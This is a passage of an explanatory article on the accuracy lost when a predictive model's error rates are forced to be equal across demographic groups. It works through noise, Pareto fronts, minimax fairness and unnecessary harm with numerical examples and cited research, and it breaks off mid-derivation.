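# The price of equal risk: how much accuracy is lost when group error rates are forced to be equal

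## Group error, irreducible noise and the demand for equal risk

The price of equal risk is the accuracy that a predictive model loses when its designers require it to make errors at the same rate for every group. Banks use predictive models to judge who will repay a loan, clinics use them to pick patients for screening, and courts use them to estimate who will return for trial. These models are rarely equally accurate for every group. A model might be wrong about one woman in five but only one man in ten. If a model already makes as few errors as possible, removing such a gap cannot reduce the total number of errors and usually increases it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning, study how large the increase is and who bears the additional errors, and lawyers and philosophers have also written about these questions.

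### Risk for a group and risk for everyone

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) sets up the problem in a way that much of the field shares. Each person has a record with three parts. The features, X, are the model's inputs, such as age, test results or a scanned image. The outcome, Y, is what the model has to predict. The group, G, is a category such as sex or ethnicity. A model h turns features into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ scores the prediction against the outcome. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Other losses depend on the size of the error. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

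The group risk of a model is its average loss on the members of one group:

R_g(h) = E[ ℓ(h(X), Y) | G = g ]

Here E stands for the average, and the part after the bar restricts that average to group g. With 0-1 loss, the group risk is simply the group's error rate. The global risk is the average loss over the whole population, which comes to the same thing as the group risks weighted by group size. If group A makes up 80% of people and group B the other 20%, then

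R(h) = 0.8 × R_A(h) + 0.2 × R_B(h)

Ordinary training minimizes global risk, which weights each group's error by the group's size, so one percentage point of error in group A counts as much as four points in group B. Where one rule suits A and another suits B, training will tend to produce the rule that suits A, simply because A is bigger.

Equal risk requires that R_A(h) = R_B(h), and likewise for any further groups. With 0-1 loss it is also called accuracy parity, which *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) explains as equally reliable predictions for all groups. Papers differ on how to measure violations. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) uses the absolute difference between two group risks. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers the ratio because a difference can hide a lopsided burden when errors are rare.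 Error rates of 1% and 3% are as far apart as 40% and 42%, but in the first case one group has three times the error rate of the other. The choice does not matter for exact equality, since a difference of zero and a ratio of one are equivalent, provided there are any errors.

### False positives and false negatives

An error rate lumps together two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome for whom the model predicts a positive one. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model misses. The two rates have different denominators, so a group's overall error depends on how common positive outcomes are in that group, which statisticians call its base rate:

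group error rate = base rate × false negative rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Two groups can therefore have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate but different group risks, because their base rates differ. Requiring both error rates to match across groups is called equalised odds, which differs from requiring equal risk.

Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the use. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, give the example of pretrial detention, where a false positive may put an innocent person in jail and a designer might care only that false positive rates match across groups. With loans, where "positive" means a deserving applicant, the false negatives are the people a bank wrongly turns away. Equal risk under 0-1 loss counts both kinds of mistake equally.

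### Why people ask for equal risk

Anti-discrimination law in various countries distinguishes two wrongs. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision about a person would change if only their group changed. Disparate impact occurs when decisions benefit or hurt one group more often than another. Zafar and colleagues added a third, disparate mistreatment, which occurs when decisions are wrong more often for one group than for another. They meant it for settings where it later becomes known who was wrongly stopped or refused. If historical records only show what biased officials decided, matching those records equally well for every group is little evidence that the new decisions are fair.

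*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) states the moral idea behind the demand for equal risk in terms of resources. Whatever a person ought to receive, the system should be equally likely to determine it correctly for everyone. On this view an error is a burden, and a model that concentrates errors in one group distributes that burden unfairly, even if nobody intended it.

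Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue instead from history that societies have built many of their tools for measuring and representing people around the better-off, treating them as the normal case, so the tools work worse for everyone else. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that performs worse on darker skin, partly because of how cameras handle light. They hold that such underperformance is an injustice in the model itself, separate from any harm done by decisions that rely on it. But their principle is weaker than equal risk, because they consider a model unjust only if its performance for disadvantaged groups could improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They also accept that a gap with an innocent statistical cause is less serious. Their argument therefore supports examining group risks and giving extra weight to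 the disadvantaged, but it doesn't establish that the risks have to be equal.

Equal risk is easy to confuse with equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, which requires the model to predict "positive" for the same share of each group. The selection rate does not depend on whether the predictions are right. In Than's notation, it can be written as a kind of group risk by assigning a "loss" of 1 to every positive prediction, but the formula then no longer includes the outcome Y.

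Equal risk requires the group risks to match but doesn't limit how high they may be, as a toy case from Zafar and colleagues shows. Three men and three women walk past a police officer, and two people in each trio are carrying a weapon. One imaginary classifier stops two of the men and two of the women, so the selection rates are equal. It stops both armed men, but only one of the armed women, along with the unarmed woman. It is therefore right about every man and wrong about two of the three women. Another classifier, which nobody would want to use, also stops two people from each trio but makes the error rates equal by being wrong about two of the men too.

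Satisfying one demand can also rule out the other. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) uses a short identity that links them:

selection rate = false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a model has a true positive rate (the share of positive cases it catches) of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If 8% of one group and 36% of the other have a positive outcome, the model selects 15.6% of the first group and 35.2% of the second. When base rates differ, a model with the same true and false positive rates in both groups can select both groups at the same rate only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, and then its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

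### Noise, group membership and chance

Some error remains however good the model is. If two patients have identical charts and only one of them dies, no function of the chart can reliably tell them apart. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, call this remaining error noise and suggest thinking of it as the effect of unobserved variables. It is also called irreducible error or Bayes error. "Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because noise depends on which features are available, and measuring another may reduce it.

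For 0-1 loss there is a simple formula, which Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, take as their starting point. Let C be the probability of a positive outcome for a person with given features and a given group. The best guess is whichever outcome is more likely, so the chance of being wrong is the probability of the less likely one:

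noise = E[ min(C, 1 − C) ]

Averaging over one group alone gives that group's noise, and two groups can differ in it.

The formula assumes that the predictor may use group membership, which makes it what Sharma and colleagues call a group-aware classifier. A group-blind model must give any two people with the same features the same prediction, or the same odds of a prediction, regardless of group. Designers may choose a group-blind model because they lack group data, for instance for privacy reasons, or because discrimination law forbids using it. Blindness concerns only the model's inputs, and other features, such as an address, may still reveal a person's group.

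Leaving out race and ethnicity can make a risk model less accurate. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained models of diabetes risk on survey data from 18,000 American adults, with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. They assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. The model without race and ethnicity used age and body mass index. It gave a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient a risk of about 1.15%, too low for screening, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. It gave a hypothetical 40-year-old White patient a risk of 1.9%, high enough for screening, although the true figure for similar patients was 1.3%. The model that included race and ethnicity put both patients on the correct side of the screening threshold.

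Finally, a model may leave part of its decision to chance. A randomised rule might predict "positive" for a certain kind of person with probability one half, so that their expected error is halfway between those of the two fixed predictions. Randomising fills the gaps between fixed rules and lets a designer tune a group's risk finely, but it is less attractive to the people concerned. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, describe corrections that sometimes disregard the classifier's output and make an arbitrary decision from the group label alone. Chen and colleagues consider randomised corrections ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

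### A worked example

Suppose that group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. The model is group-blind, and its only input is which of two cells a person falls into. The cells could be a low and a high reading on a cheap medical test, where "positive" means that the person has the disease.

| | Share of each group in the cell | Positive outcomes, group A | Positive outcomes, group B | Positive outcomes, everyone |
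| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 1 | 80% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Cell 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Both cells | 100% | 8% | 36% | 13.6% |

The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted 80 to 20. In cell 2, for example, it is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. Every cell has the same mix of the two groups, so a person's cell gives no information about their group.

Consider first the rule that predicts "negative" for everyone. It is wrong about exactly those people whose outcome is positive, so with 0-1 loss the risks are

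- group A: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08
- group B: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.36
- everyone: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.136

No group-blind rule is more accurate. In cell 1, predicting "positive" would be wrong 91% of the time instead of 9%, and in cell 2 it would be wrong 68% of the time instead of 32%. Randomising within a cell gives an error rate between those figures, so it cannot help either. A clinician who knew that a patient was from group B and had a high reading would think disease very likely, but a group-blind model has to make the same prediction for everyone in the cell, and most of them are from group A.

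The rule selects nobody from either group, so its selection rates are equal. In both groups its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 100%, so it also satisfies equalised odds. Even so, group B's risk is four and a half times group A's.

Part of that gap is noise. In group A, the positive outcome is the less likely one in both cells, so the group's noise is 0.08, equal to its risk under this rule. In group B, the less likely outcome is the positive one in cell 1, at 25%, and the negative one in cell 2, at 20%, so the group's noise is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24. A group-aware model could lower B's risk to 0.24 and leave A's at 0.08 by predicting "positive" only for members of B in cell 2.

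The group-blind model does not have that option, but it can switch cell 2 to "positive" for everybody and keep cell 1 at "negative". Group A's risk is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20, and group B's is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.24. The selection rate is still 20% in both groups.

| Rule | Risk of group A | Risk of group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Negative" in both cells | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| "Positive" in cell 2 on a coin toss | 0.14 | 0.30 |
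| "Positive" in cell 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

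## The price of equal risk and its two parts

None of the rules described so far gives groups A and B exactly the same risk. The rule that predicts "positive" in cell 2 and "negative" in cell 1 comes closest, with a risk of 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B. A group-blind model can close the remaining gap, but only by making more mistakes on both groups.

### Defining the price

Let H be the set of models from which a designer may choose. The price of equal risk is the lowest global risk among the equal-risk models in H, minus the lowest global risk among all the models in H:

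price = min { R(h) : h in H and R_A(h) = R_B(h) } − min { R(h) : h in H }

The price is never negative, because the equal-risk models are also in H. It is zero only if a model with the lowest global risk has equal group risks. When every group has the same risk, the global risk equals it, so the first term of the formula is the lowest error rate that all groups can share.

For the worked example, let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of predicting "positive" in cell 1 and in cell 2. The group risks are

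R_A = 0.08 + 0.72 × p1 + 0.12 × p2

R_B = 0.36 + 0.40 × p1 − 0.12 × p2

Raising p2 takes error away from B and adds the same amount to A. Raising p1 adds error to both groups, but more to A, since 95% of A's members in cell 1 have a negative outcome and only 75% of B's do. Even with p2 at its maximum of 1, A's risk is still 0.04 below B's, so equality requires some "positive" predictions in cell 1. Setting the two risks equal gives p1 = 0.875 − 0.75 × p2, and the risk that both groups then share is 0.71 − 0.42 × p2. It is lowest when p2 = 1 and p1 = 0.125. The best equal-risk rule therefore predicts "positive" for everyone in cell 2 and for a random eighth of the people in cell 1:

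- group A: 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.29
- group B: 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.125 − 0.12 = 0.29

The most accurate group-blind rule, which predicts "negative" for everyone, has a global risk of 0.136. The price of equal risk is 0.290 − 0.136 = 0.154, or about 15 extra mistakes per hundred people.

Such a direct solution is rarely possible for larger models. *Loss Balancing for Fair Supervised Learning* (2023) points out that finding the best predictor with equal expected losses is a non-convex problem, so a step-by-step search can stop at a solution that is not the best.

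### What the price depends on

Papers differ in how they use the original error when they report the price. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) reports the relative increase in error over the unconstrained model. By that measure the price in the example is 113%, because error rises by 0.154 from an original 0.136. The same rise from an original error of 0.40 would be a price of only 39%.

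The price also depends on the loss function. Under the Brier score, the model assigns a probability to each cell. The most accurate group-blind model assigns the overall rates, 9% and 32%, and has a global risk of 0.109. The best equal-risk model assigns about 26% and 82%, which gives both groups a risk of 0.182, so the price is 0.073. This is about half the price measured by counting mistakes, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Brier score averages squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

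The price of equal risk depends on the sizes of the groups, even if nothing changes inside them. The best equal-risk rule has a risk of 0.29 whatever the sizes, but the lowest global risk without the constraint varies. If A and B are equally large, that risk is 0.22, so the price is 0.07. If B makes up 80% of the population, ordinary training already produces a rule that predicts "positive" in cell 2, the global risk is 0.232, and the price is 0.058. In this example, the price rises as the worse-off group shrinks, because almost everyone who bears the extra errors then belongs to the other group.

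The price also depends on H. If the designer rules out randomising, the two cells allow only four rules, whose risks for A and B are (0.08, 0.36), (0.20, 0.24), (0.80, 0.76) and (0.92, 0.64). None of these rules has equal risk, so the price is undefined. Allowing the model to use group membership lowers the price of equal risk.

Finally, a model's accuracy does not determine the price of equal risk. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) constructs two data sources on which the best unconstrained predictors have the same error rate. A fairness constraint adds no error on one source but raises the lowest achievable error on the other, where the noise falls on a particular group.

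### Dominance, the Pareto front and the minimax point

The price is a single number for the whole population, so it doesn't show which groups gain and which lose. The usual way to track each group separately is Pareto dominance, a concept from economics. Martinez and colleagues define one model as dominating another if its risk is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. The Pareto front of H is the set of models that no other model in H dominates. From a model on the front, the designer can reduce one group's risk only by raising another's. The minimax point is the model on the front whose worst group risk is lowest.

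In the worked example, any rule with p1 above zero is off the front, because lowering p1 helps both groups. The front is therefore the set of rules with p1 = 0, which runs from "negative" in both cells to "positive" only in cell 2 and includes the random mixtures between them. B's risk can't go below 0.24, so "positive" only in cell 2 is the minimax point.

| Rule | Risk of A | Risk of B | Global risk | Gap |
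| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Negative" in both cells | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.136 | 0.28 |
| "Positive" in cell 2 (minimax point) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.208 | 0.04 |
| "Positive" in cell 2 and for an eighth of cell 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.290 | 0 |

Each of these rules is the best choice for a designer with a particular goal. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe a utilitarian designer, who minimises total error and would predict "negative" for everyone. Their Rawlsian designer, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the higher of the two group risks and would choose the minimax point. An egalitarian designer minimises the gap between those risks, uses total error only to break ties, and would choose the equal-risk rule.

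People also defend compromises on the front other than the minimax point. One is to minimise the larger regret, where a group's regret is how far its risk is above the lowest risk that any model in H could give it. In the example those lowest risks are 0.08 for A and 0.24 for B, and minimising the larger regret leads to the coin-toss rule, with risks of 0.14 and 0.30, each 0.06 above the group's best. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats the groups as parties bargaining over a shared model. Han and colleagues prefer to equalise the fraction of the possible improvement over some baseline that each group receives. If the baseline is pure guessing, their rule gives A a risk of about 0.154 and B about 0.286, and each group gets 82% of its possible improvement. The method needs a baseline that every group can improve on, so the common default of always predicting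 the more frequent outcome wouldn't work here, because it is already the best rule for A.

These differences can be large with real data. When Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, minimising regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than a simple average would have. Equalising the fractions gave each group 57% of its possible improvement. All these criteria can lead to points on the front, so a designer who avoids unnecessary harm must still choose how to share the errors.

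The term "Pareto front" also has another meaning in this field. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), for example, studies a front between the decision-maker's utility and a measure of group fairness. All three rules in the table lie on the front between global risk and the gap, because no group-blind rule has both a lower global risk and a smaller gap. But the equal-risk rule is not on the front of group risks. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, note both uses and consider only trade-offs between groups. A claim that a fair model is "Pareto optimal" is ambiguous unless it specifies the front.

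### How "no unnecessary harm" became a formal condition

In 2019, Martinez and colleagues sought a standard of fairness for healthcare, where avoiding harm is a core principle. Citing work by Berk Ustun, Yang Liu and David Parkes, they argued that a medical model should be as close to fair as possible without unnecessarily harming any group. To make this precise, they considered only models on the Pareto front and chose the one with the smallest gap between group risks.

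In their 2020 paper, Martinez and colleagues kept the condition but selected the minimax point instead, which they showed gives the same result when there are two groups. They also said that requiring a model to be on the front rules out "laziness", because a model off the front could do better for some group without doing worse for any other. They left policymakers to decide whether to go further and accept unnecessary harm for the sake of exact equality. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) generalises the 2019 approach by searching the front for the model that does best on the designer's preferred fairness metric.

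Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) made a similar proposal in *What is Fair?*. They wanted a model on the front where each group's accuracy is about the same proportion of the best available for that group. Their example uses artificial data and a single cut-off on one feature. The most accurate cut-off with equal results is right 60% of the time for both groups, so equality seems to leave both worse off than another cut-off, which is right 71% of the time for one group and 63% for the other.

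Much of that harm, however, comes from insisting on a single fixed cut-off. The same illustration includes one cut-off with accuracies of 83% and 55% for the two groups, and another with 63% and 77%. Using the first for a random third of people and the second for everyone else would give both groups about 70% accuracy. That is better for both than 60%, and better for the worse-off group than the proposed compromise. Both the price of equal risk and whether the harm is unnecessary depend on which models are allowed.

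### Splitting the price

The price of 0.154 in the worked example has two parts, with the minimax point between them. Moving from "negative" in both cells to "positive" in cell 2 raises A's risk by 0.12 and lowers B's by 0.12. Because A is four times as large, the global risk rises by

0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.072

This part is necessary harm, since no group-blind rule can lower B's risk below 0.36 without raising A's above 0.08. Going on to the equal-risk rule then raises A's risk by another 0.09 and B's by 0.05, which adds

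0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.082

This part is unnecessary harm. It accounts for more than half of the price and leaves both groups worse off. It also adds very little equality, closing only four percentage points of the 28-point gap between the groups. The necessary part closes the other 24.

Martinez and colleagues define unnecessary harm but don't divide the price into amounts. The figures of 0.072 and 0.082 follow from their definition if one divides the price at the minimax point. Other divisions are possible. For example, a mixture on the front could give B the same risk as the equal-risk rule does, 0.29, while leaving A at 0.15. If only the harm required for that improvement in B's risk counted as necessary, the necessary part would be 0.042 and the unnecessary part 0.112. In this example, the minimax point gives the lowest estimate of unnecessary harm of all the points on the front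 that dominate the equal-risk rule.

The division matters because a before-and-after comparison would miss the avoidable part of the loss. An auditor who compared only the most accurate rule with the equal-risk rule would see B's error rate fall from 36% to 29% while A's rose from 8% to 29%. This would look like a large loss for A in exchange for a smaller gain for B, although the designer could have given both groups error rates below 29%.

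The 0.072 figure also understates what A loses, because it combines 9.6 extra mistakes about members of A with 2.4 fewer about members of B for every hundred people in the population. If the groups were the same size, the net figure would be zero, though A's error rate would still have risen by 12 percentage points. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds a similar problem in linear regressions estimated from limited data. Estimation error can raise one group's risk and lower the other's, so a weighted total may show little change.

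The split between the necessary and unnecessary parts also depends on the loss. Under the Brier score, the minimax model assigns probabilities of 25% and 80% to the two cells, with risks of 0.174 for A and 0.182 for B. Of the price of 0.073, about 0.067 is necessary and 0.007 unnecessary (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Because the model can assign intermediate probabilities, it can come close to equal risk while keeping B's risk near its minimum.

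Liang and colleagues give a test for whether there will be an unnecessary part when designers may randomise. The test compares the two groups' risks under the rule that is best for A and under the rule that is best for B. If each group has the lower risk under its own best rule, the features are "group-balanced", and the front reaches the line of equal risk. If one group has the lower risk under both rules, the features are "group-skewed". The gap may still close beyond the end of the front, but only by making both groups worse off. The worked example is skewed, because A has the lower risk under both its own best rule (0.08 against 0.36) and B's (0.20 against 0.24).

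Balance arises when a feature means different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address might signal good credit among high earners, who move for better opportunities, and poor credit among low earners, who move after evictions. Skew arises when the features predict the outcome better for one group. In their numerical illustration, a yes-or-no score predicts the outcome with an error rate of 1/4 in one group and 1/3 in the other, and the same rule is best for both. Working out the other rules shows that the two error rates are equal only at 1/2, no better than tossing a coin, so the price of equal risk in this example is all unnecessary harm.

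### Two lemmas about equal risk

In the favourable case, some model on the Pareto front has equal group risks. Lemma 3.1 in the 2020 paper by Martinez and colleagues shows that this model has the lowest worst group risk of any model on the front. Suppose its shared risk is c and another model on the front had a worst group risk below c. Every group's risk under the other model would then be below c, so it would dominate the equal-risk model, which could not have been on the front. A designer who wants equal risks and one who wants to help the worst-off group can therefore agree on the same risks, and the price contains no unnecessary harm.

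By Lemma 3.2, no equal-risk model in H, whether or not it lies on the front, gives any group a lower risk than the minimax point does. Let m be the worst group risk at the minimax point and c the shared risk of an equal-risk model. If c were less than m, the equal-risk model would have a lower worst risk than the minimax point, and so would any model on the front that dominated it. That contradicts the definition of the minimax point, so c is at least m. Every group's risk at the minimax point is at most m, and therefore at most c. In the example, c is 0.29 and m is 0.24, so neither group has a lower risk under the equal-risk rule than under "positive" in cell 2.

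The lemma also gives another way to equalize risks, which is to start from the minimax point and raise the risk of every better-off group to m. The result is at least as good for every group as any equal-risk model in H.

In the example, a designer could keep "positive" in cell 2, leave B's predictions alone and reverse one in 15 of the predictions about members of A, chosen at random. A's risk becomes 0.20 × 14/15 + 0.80 × 1/15 = 0.24, the same as B's, which is better for both groups than 0.29. Compared with the minimax point, the extra errors fall only on A and add 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 to the global risk instead of 0.082. But the correction requires knowing who belongs to A, and a designer who knew that could also have used it to make better predictions in the first place.

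Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use the same reasoning to criticise equal error rates. They describe finding a minimax model and then deliberately inflating the errors of better-off groups as an "optimal algorithm" for equality, one that exposes what is wrong with the goal. Their criticism is sound, but they also recommend minimax models because these do not need group membership as an input, and a model without that input may be unable to worsen its predictions for one group alone. In the worked example, a group-blind designer who starts from the minimax point can equalise the error rates only at 0.29. Equalising errors without using group membership can therefore be worse than their recipe suggests, because it also raises the error rate of the group it was meant to help.

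### Three or more groups

With two groups, a smaller gap and a lower worst risk go together along the front. With more groups they can conflict. Suppose that a designer has two models for groups D, E and F, and may also mix them at random:

| Model | Risk of D | Risk of E | Risk of F | Gap between highest and lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

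Neither model dominates the other, because D and E do better under the first and F does better under the second. The 2019 rule of Martinez and colleagues, which minimizes the gap among models on the front, selects the second model, while the minimax rule selects the first. In their 2020 paper, they mention this kind of case as a reason to prefer the minimax point. A model can raise both the lowest and the highest risk, shrink the gap between them, and still count as efficient because a third group benefits.

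Such a case also shows a weakness in the formal condition. By the definition, switching from the first model to the second does no unnecessary harm, because F gains. But E, which already had the most errors, ends up with more. One group's gain is a weak justification for harming another that was already worse off. With two groups, this problem doesn't arise when the change benefits the worse-off one.

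There may also be several minimax models, because the other groups' risks may still vary once the worst group's risk is as low as possible. The split of the price then depends on which model is chosen. Diana and colleagues suggested in 2020 that designers break the tie by choosing the minimax model with the lowest overall error. This makes the necessary part of the price as small as possible and counts the rest as unnecessary.

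A year later, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, proposed instead choosing among the minimax models by minimising the second-highest group risk, then the third-highest, and so on. They found that this method is sensitive to small measurement errors. For example, one model might have error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another 52%, 0% and 50%. Only the first is minimax. But if the designer overestimates the lowest possible worst risk by one percentage point, an even random mixture of the two also becomes acceptable, with error rates of 51%, 25% and 25%. The one-point mistake can therefore change the error rates of the second and third groups by 25 points each. If the three groups are equally large, the average error rate rises only from 33.3% to 33.7%, so the price would barely reflect these changes.

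Lemma 3.2 survives all this, because its proof doesn't depend on the number of groups or on which minimax model one picks.

### A model class that is too small

Suppose the clinic in the worked example skips the test to save money. With no input, the model can only predict "positive" for everyone with the same probability p. A's risk is 0.08 + 0.84 × p and B's is 0.36 + 0.28 × p, so any p above zero raises the risk for both groups. The front shrinks to the single rule that predicts "negative" for everyone, which is now the minimax point and by definition does no unnecessary harm. Equal risk requires p = 0.5, which gives both groups a risk of 0.5. The price is 0.364, all of it unnecessary.

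B's error rate of 36% is avoidable, since the clinic could reduce it to 24% by running the test. The definition compares a model only with the other models in H, so it doesn't account for harm that results from the choice of H. A company could satisfy the condition by restricting itself to poor models.

Such restrictions are common. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, distinguish the lowest worst-group error that any classifier could achieve from the lowest achievable by adjusting a threshold on an existing model's score. They work with the restricted version because owners of proprietary systems often can't or won't retrain them. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) measures a related loss, the "cost of coupling". It is the largest difference, over all possible populations, between the error of the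 best shared classifier of a given type and the error of the best set of separate classifiers, one for each group. This loss can be large for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, but it is zero for decision trees of unlimited size, because a large enough tree can contain a separate rule for each group.

A small model class can also hide levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is often the most accurate way to satisfy a group fairness measure, but that it does not occur when models are not expressive enough to treat groups differently. The worked example partly supports this, since B's risk falls from 0.36 under the most accurate group-blind rule to 0.29 under the equal-risk rule. But B could gain only because the group-blind rule was designed mostly around A and served B badly, and the last part of the move to equal risk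 still harms both groups.

### A badly trained baseline

The price is defined by comparing equal-risk models with the best unconstrained model, but in practice people often compare them with whatever model an organisation already uses. Suppose a clinic's model predicts "negative" in cell 2 and, through poor training, "positive" for a random quarter of cell 1. Its risks are 0.26 for A and 0.46 for B, and its global risk is 0.30. Replacing it with the best equal-risk rule reduces the global risk to 0.29, so the price of equality seems negative when measured against the clinic's model.

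The clinic's gain comes from fixing a bad model. The minimax rule, with risks of 0.20 for A and 0.24 for B, would have improved on the old model for both groups, whereas the equal-risk rule helps only B and raises A's risk from 0.26 to 0.29. A finding that fairness did not reduce accuracy may therefore reflect a poor starting model more than the price of equal risk.

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for this kind of slack. An analyst uses part of the data to find a candidate replacement for the existing algorithm, and the rest to check whether the candidate is both more accurate for each group and less unequal between them. The analyst repeats this with different random splits so that the result does not depend on a single lucky one. Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that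 a hospital used to choose patients for extra care, and found that large improvements in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. Whether a fairer alternative exists matters legally in the United States. An organisation there may sometimes defend a policy with unequal effects as a business necessity, but the defence can fail if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

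A poor baseline also makes the word "harm" confusing. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains separate classifiers and requires that each group prefer its own for accuracy. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) checks that no group does worse than under an ordinarily trained model. Neither condition is equivalent to being on the Pareto front. Moving from "negative" in both cells to the minimax point harms A compared with the ordinary model, though none of the harm is unnecessary. Conversely, the clinic could replace its bad model with one that predicts "positive" for an eighth of cell 1 and nobody in cell 2. Both groups would do better, at 0.17 and 0.41, but the new model would still be off the front.

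Poor training can also distort the comparison in the other direction, if the fairness method itself makes the model worse. Zietlow and colleagues trained image classifiers on a dataset of celebrity faces, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between men and women. As the penalty improved the fairness measure, accuracy fell even for the worst-performing group.

Their explanation is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves almost no error to redistribute between groups. The gap appears on new images, where it depends mainly on how well the model generalises for each group. A penalty calculated on the training images has little effect on that gap, but a method can still reduce the measured unfairness by making the model less accurate for everybody. This loss of accuracy comes from the training method, and it may be much larger than the price of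 equal risk for the same class of models.

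## Whether equal risk can be reached when groups differ in noise

With 0-1 loss, a designer who may randomise can always make the group risks equal, because predicting by a fair coin flip is wrong half the time for every group, however common positive outcomes are and however hard they are to predict. With the Brier score, giving everybody a probability of one half also works, and every group then has a risk of 0.25. Neither model is useful, though, and a designer can equalise the risks without unnecessary harm only if an equal-risk model lies on the Pareto front. Whether one does depends partly on how much noise each group has and partly on how much the best predictions differ between groups.

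### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split a group's error into three parts, using a decomposition that Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, published in 2000. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The trained models will not always agree about a particular person. Under 0-1 loss, the prediction that most of them make is the "main prediction" for that person, and under squared loss it is their average. The best possible prediction is the one that a predictor with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would make. The parts are then:

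- noise, the expected loss of the best possible prediction
- bias, the loss of the main prediction when scored against the best possible one
- variance, the average loss of the trained models' predictions when scored against the main prediction

Averaging these over a group's members gives the group's expected risk:

R_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g

With squared loss the parts simply add up. With 0-1 loss they need a correction, because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. Suppose that a person's less likely outcome has probability n, and that a trained model departs from the best prediction with probability q. The chance of an error is then

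(1 − q) × n + q × (1 − n) = n + q × (1 − 2n)

The term n is the noise, and the rest is excess error from bias and variance together. The excess is never negative, because n is at most one half. It is small when n is close to one half, because neither guess is then much better than the other. Chen and colleagues write the same quantity with coefficients on the noise and the variance. The variance coefficient is negative where the main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from that prediction makes the better guess.

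In the worked example, the best group-blind rule that equalizes risk gives both groups a risk of 0.29. Group A's risk is 0.08 noise plus 0.21 excess error, and group B's is 0.24 noise plus 0.05 excess error. A has 0.16 less noise than B but 0.16 more excess error, so the two differences cancel.

Some such cancellation is unavoidable, which is the content of Proposition 1 in Chen and colleagues' paper. If two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal expected risks unless the designer obtains more information or accepts more bias or variance than the best possible predictor has. To prove it, write out the condition that the two groups have the same risk and rearrange it:

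noise_B − noise_A = (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)

The best possible predictor has no bias and no variance, so its risk for each group equals that group's noise. Because the groups differ in noise, its risks are unequal. Any model with equal risks must therefore have bias or variance for at least one group.

The proposition shows that an equal-risk model needs bias, but not that the harm is unnecessary. Its benchmark is a group-aware predictor, and a group-blind model usually has some bias relative to that benchmark even when it is on the Pareto front. For example, predicting "negative" in both cells gives B an excess error of 0.12, and predicting "positive" in cell 2 gives A an excess error of 0.12, yet both rules are on the front.

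### Comparing the noise gap with the cost of sharing a model

Theorem 4.2 in the 2020 paper by Martinez and colleagues describes the models on the front when data are unlimited and the model class is unrestricted. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, let C_g(x) be the probability of a positive outcome for a member of group g with features x. The risk of a model h for that group is

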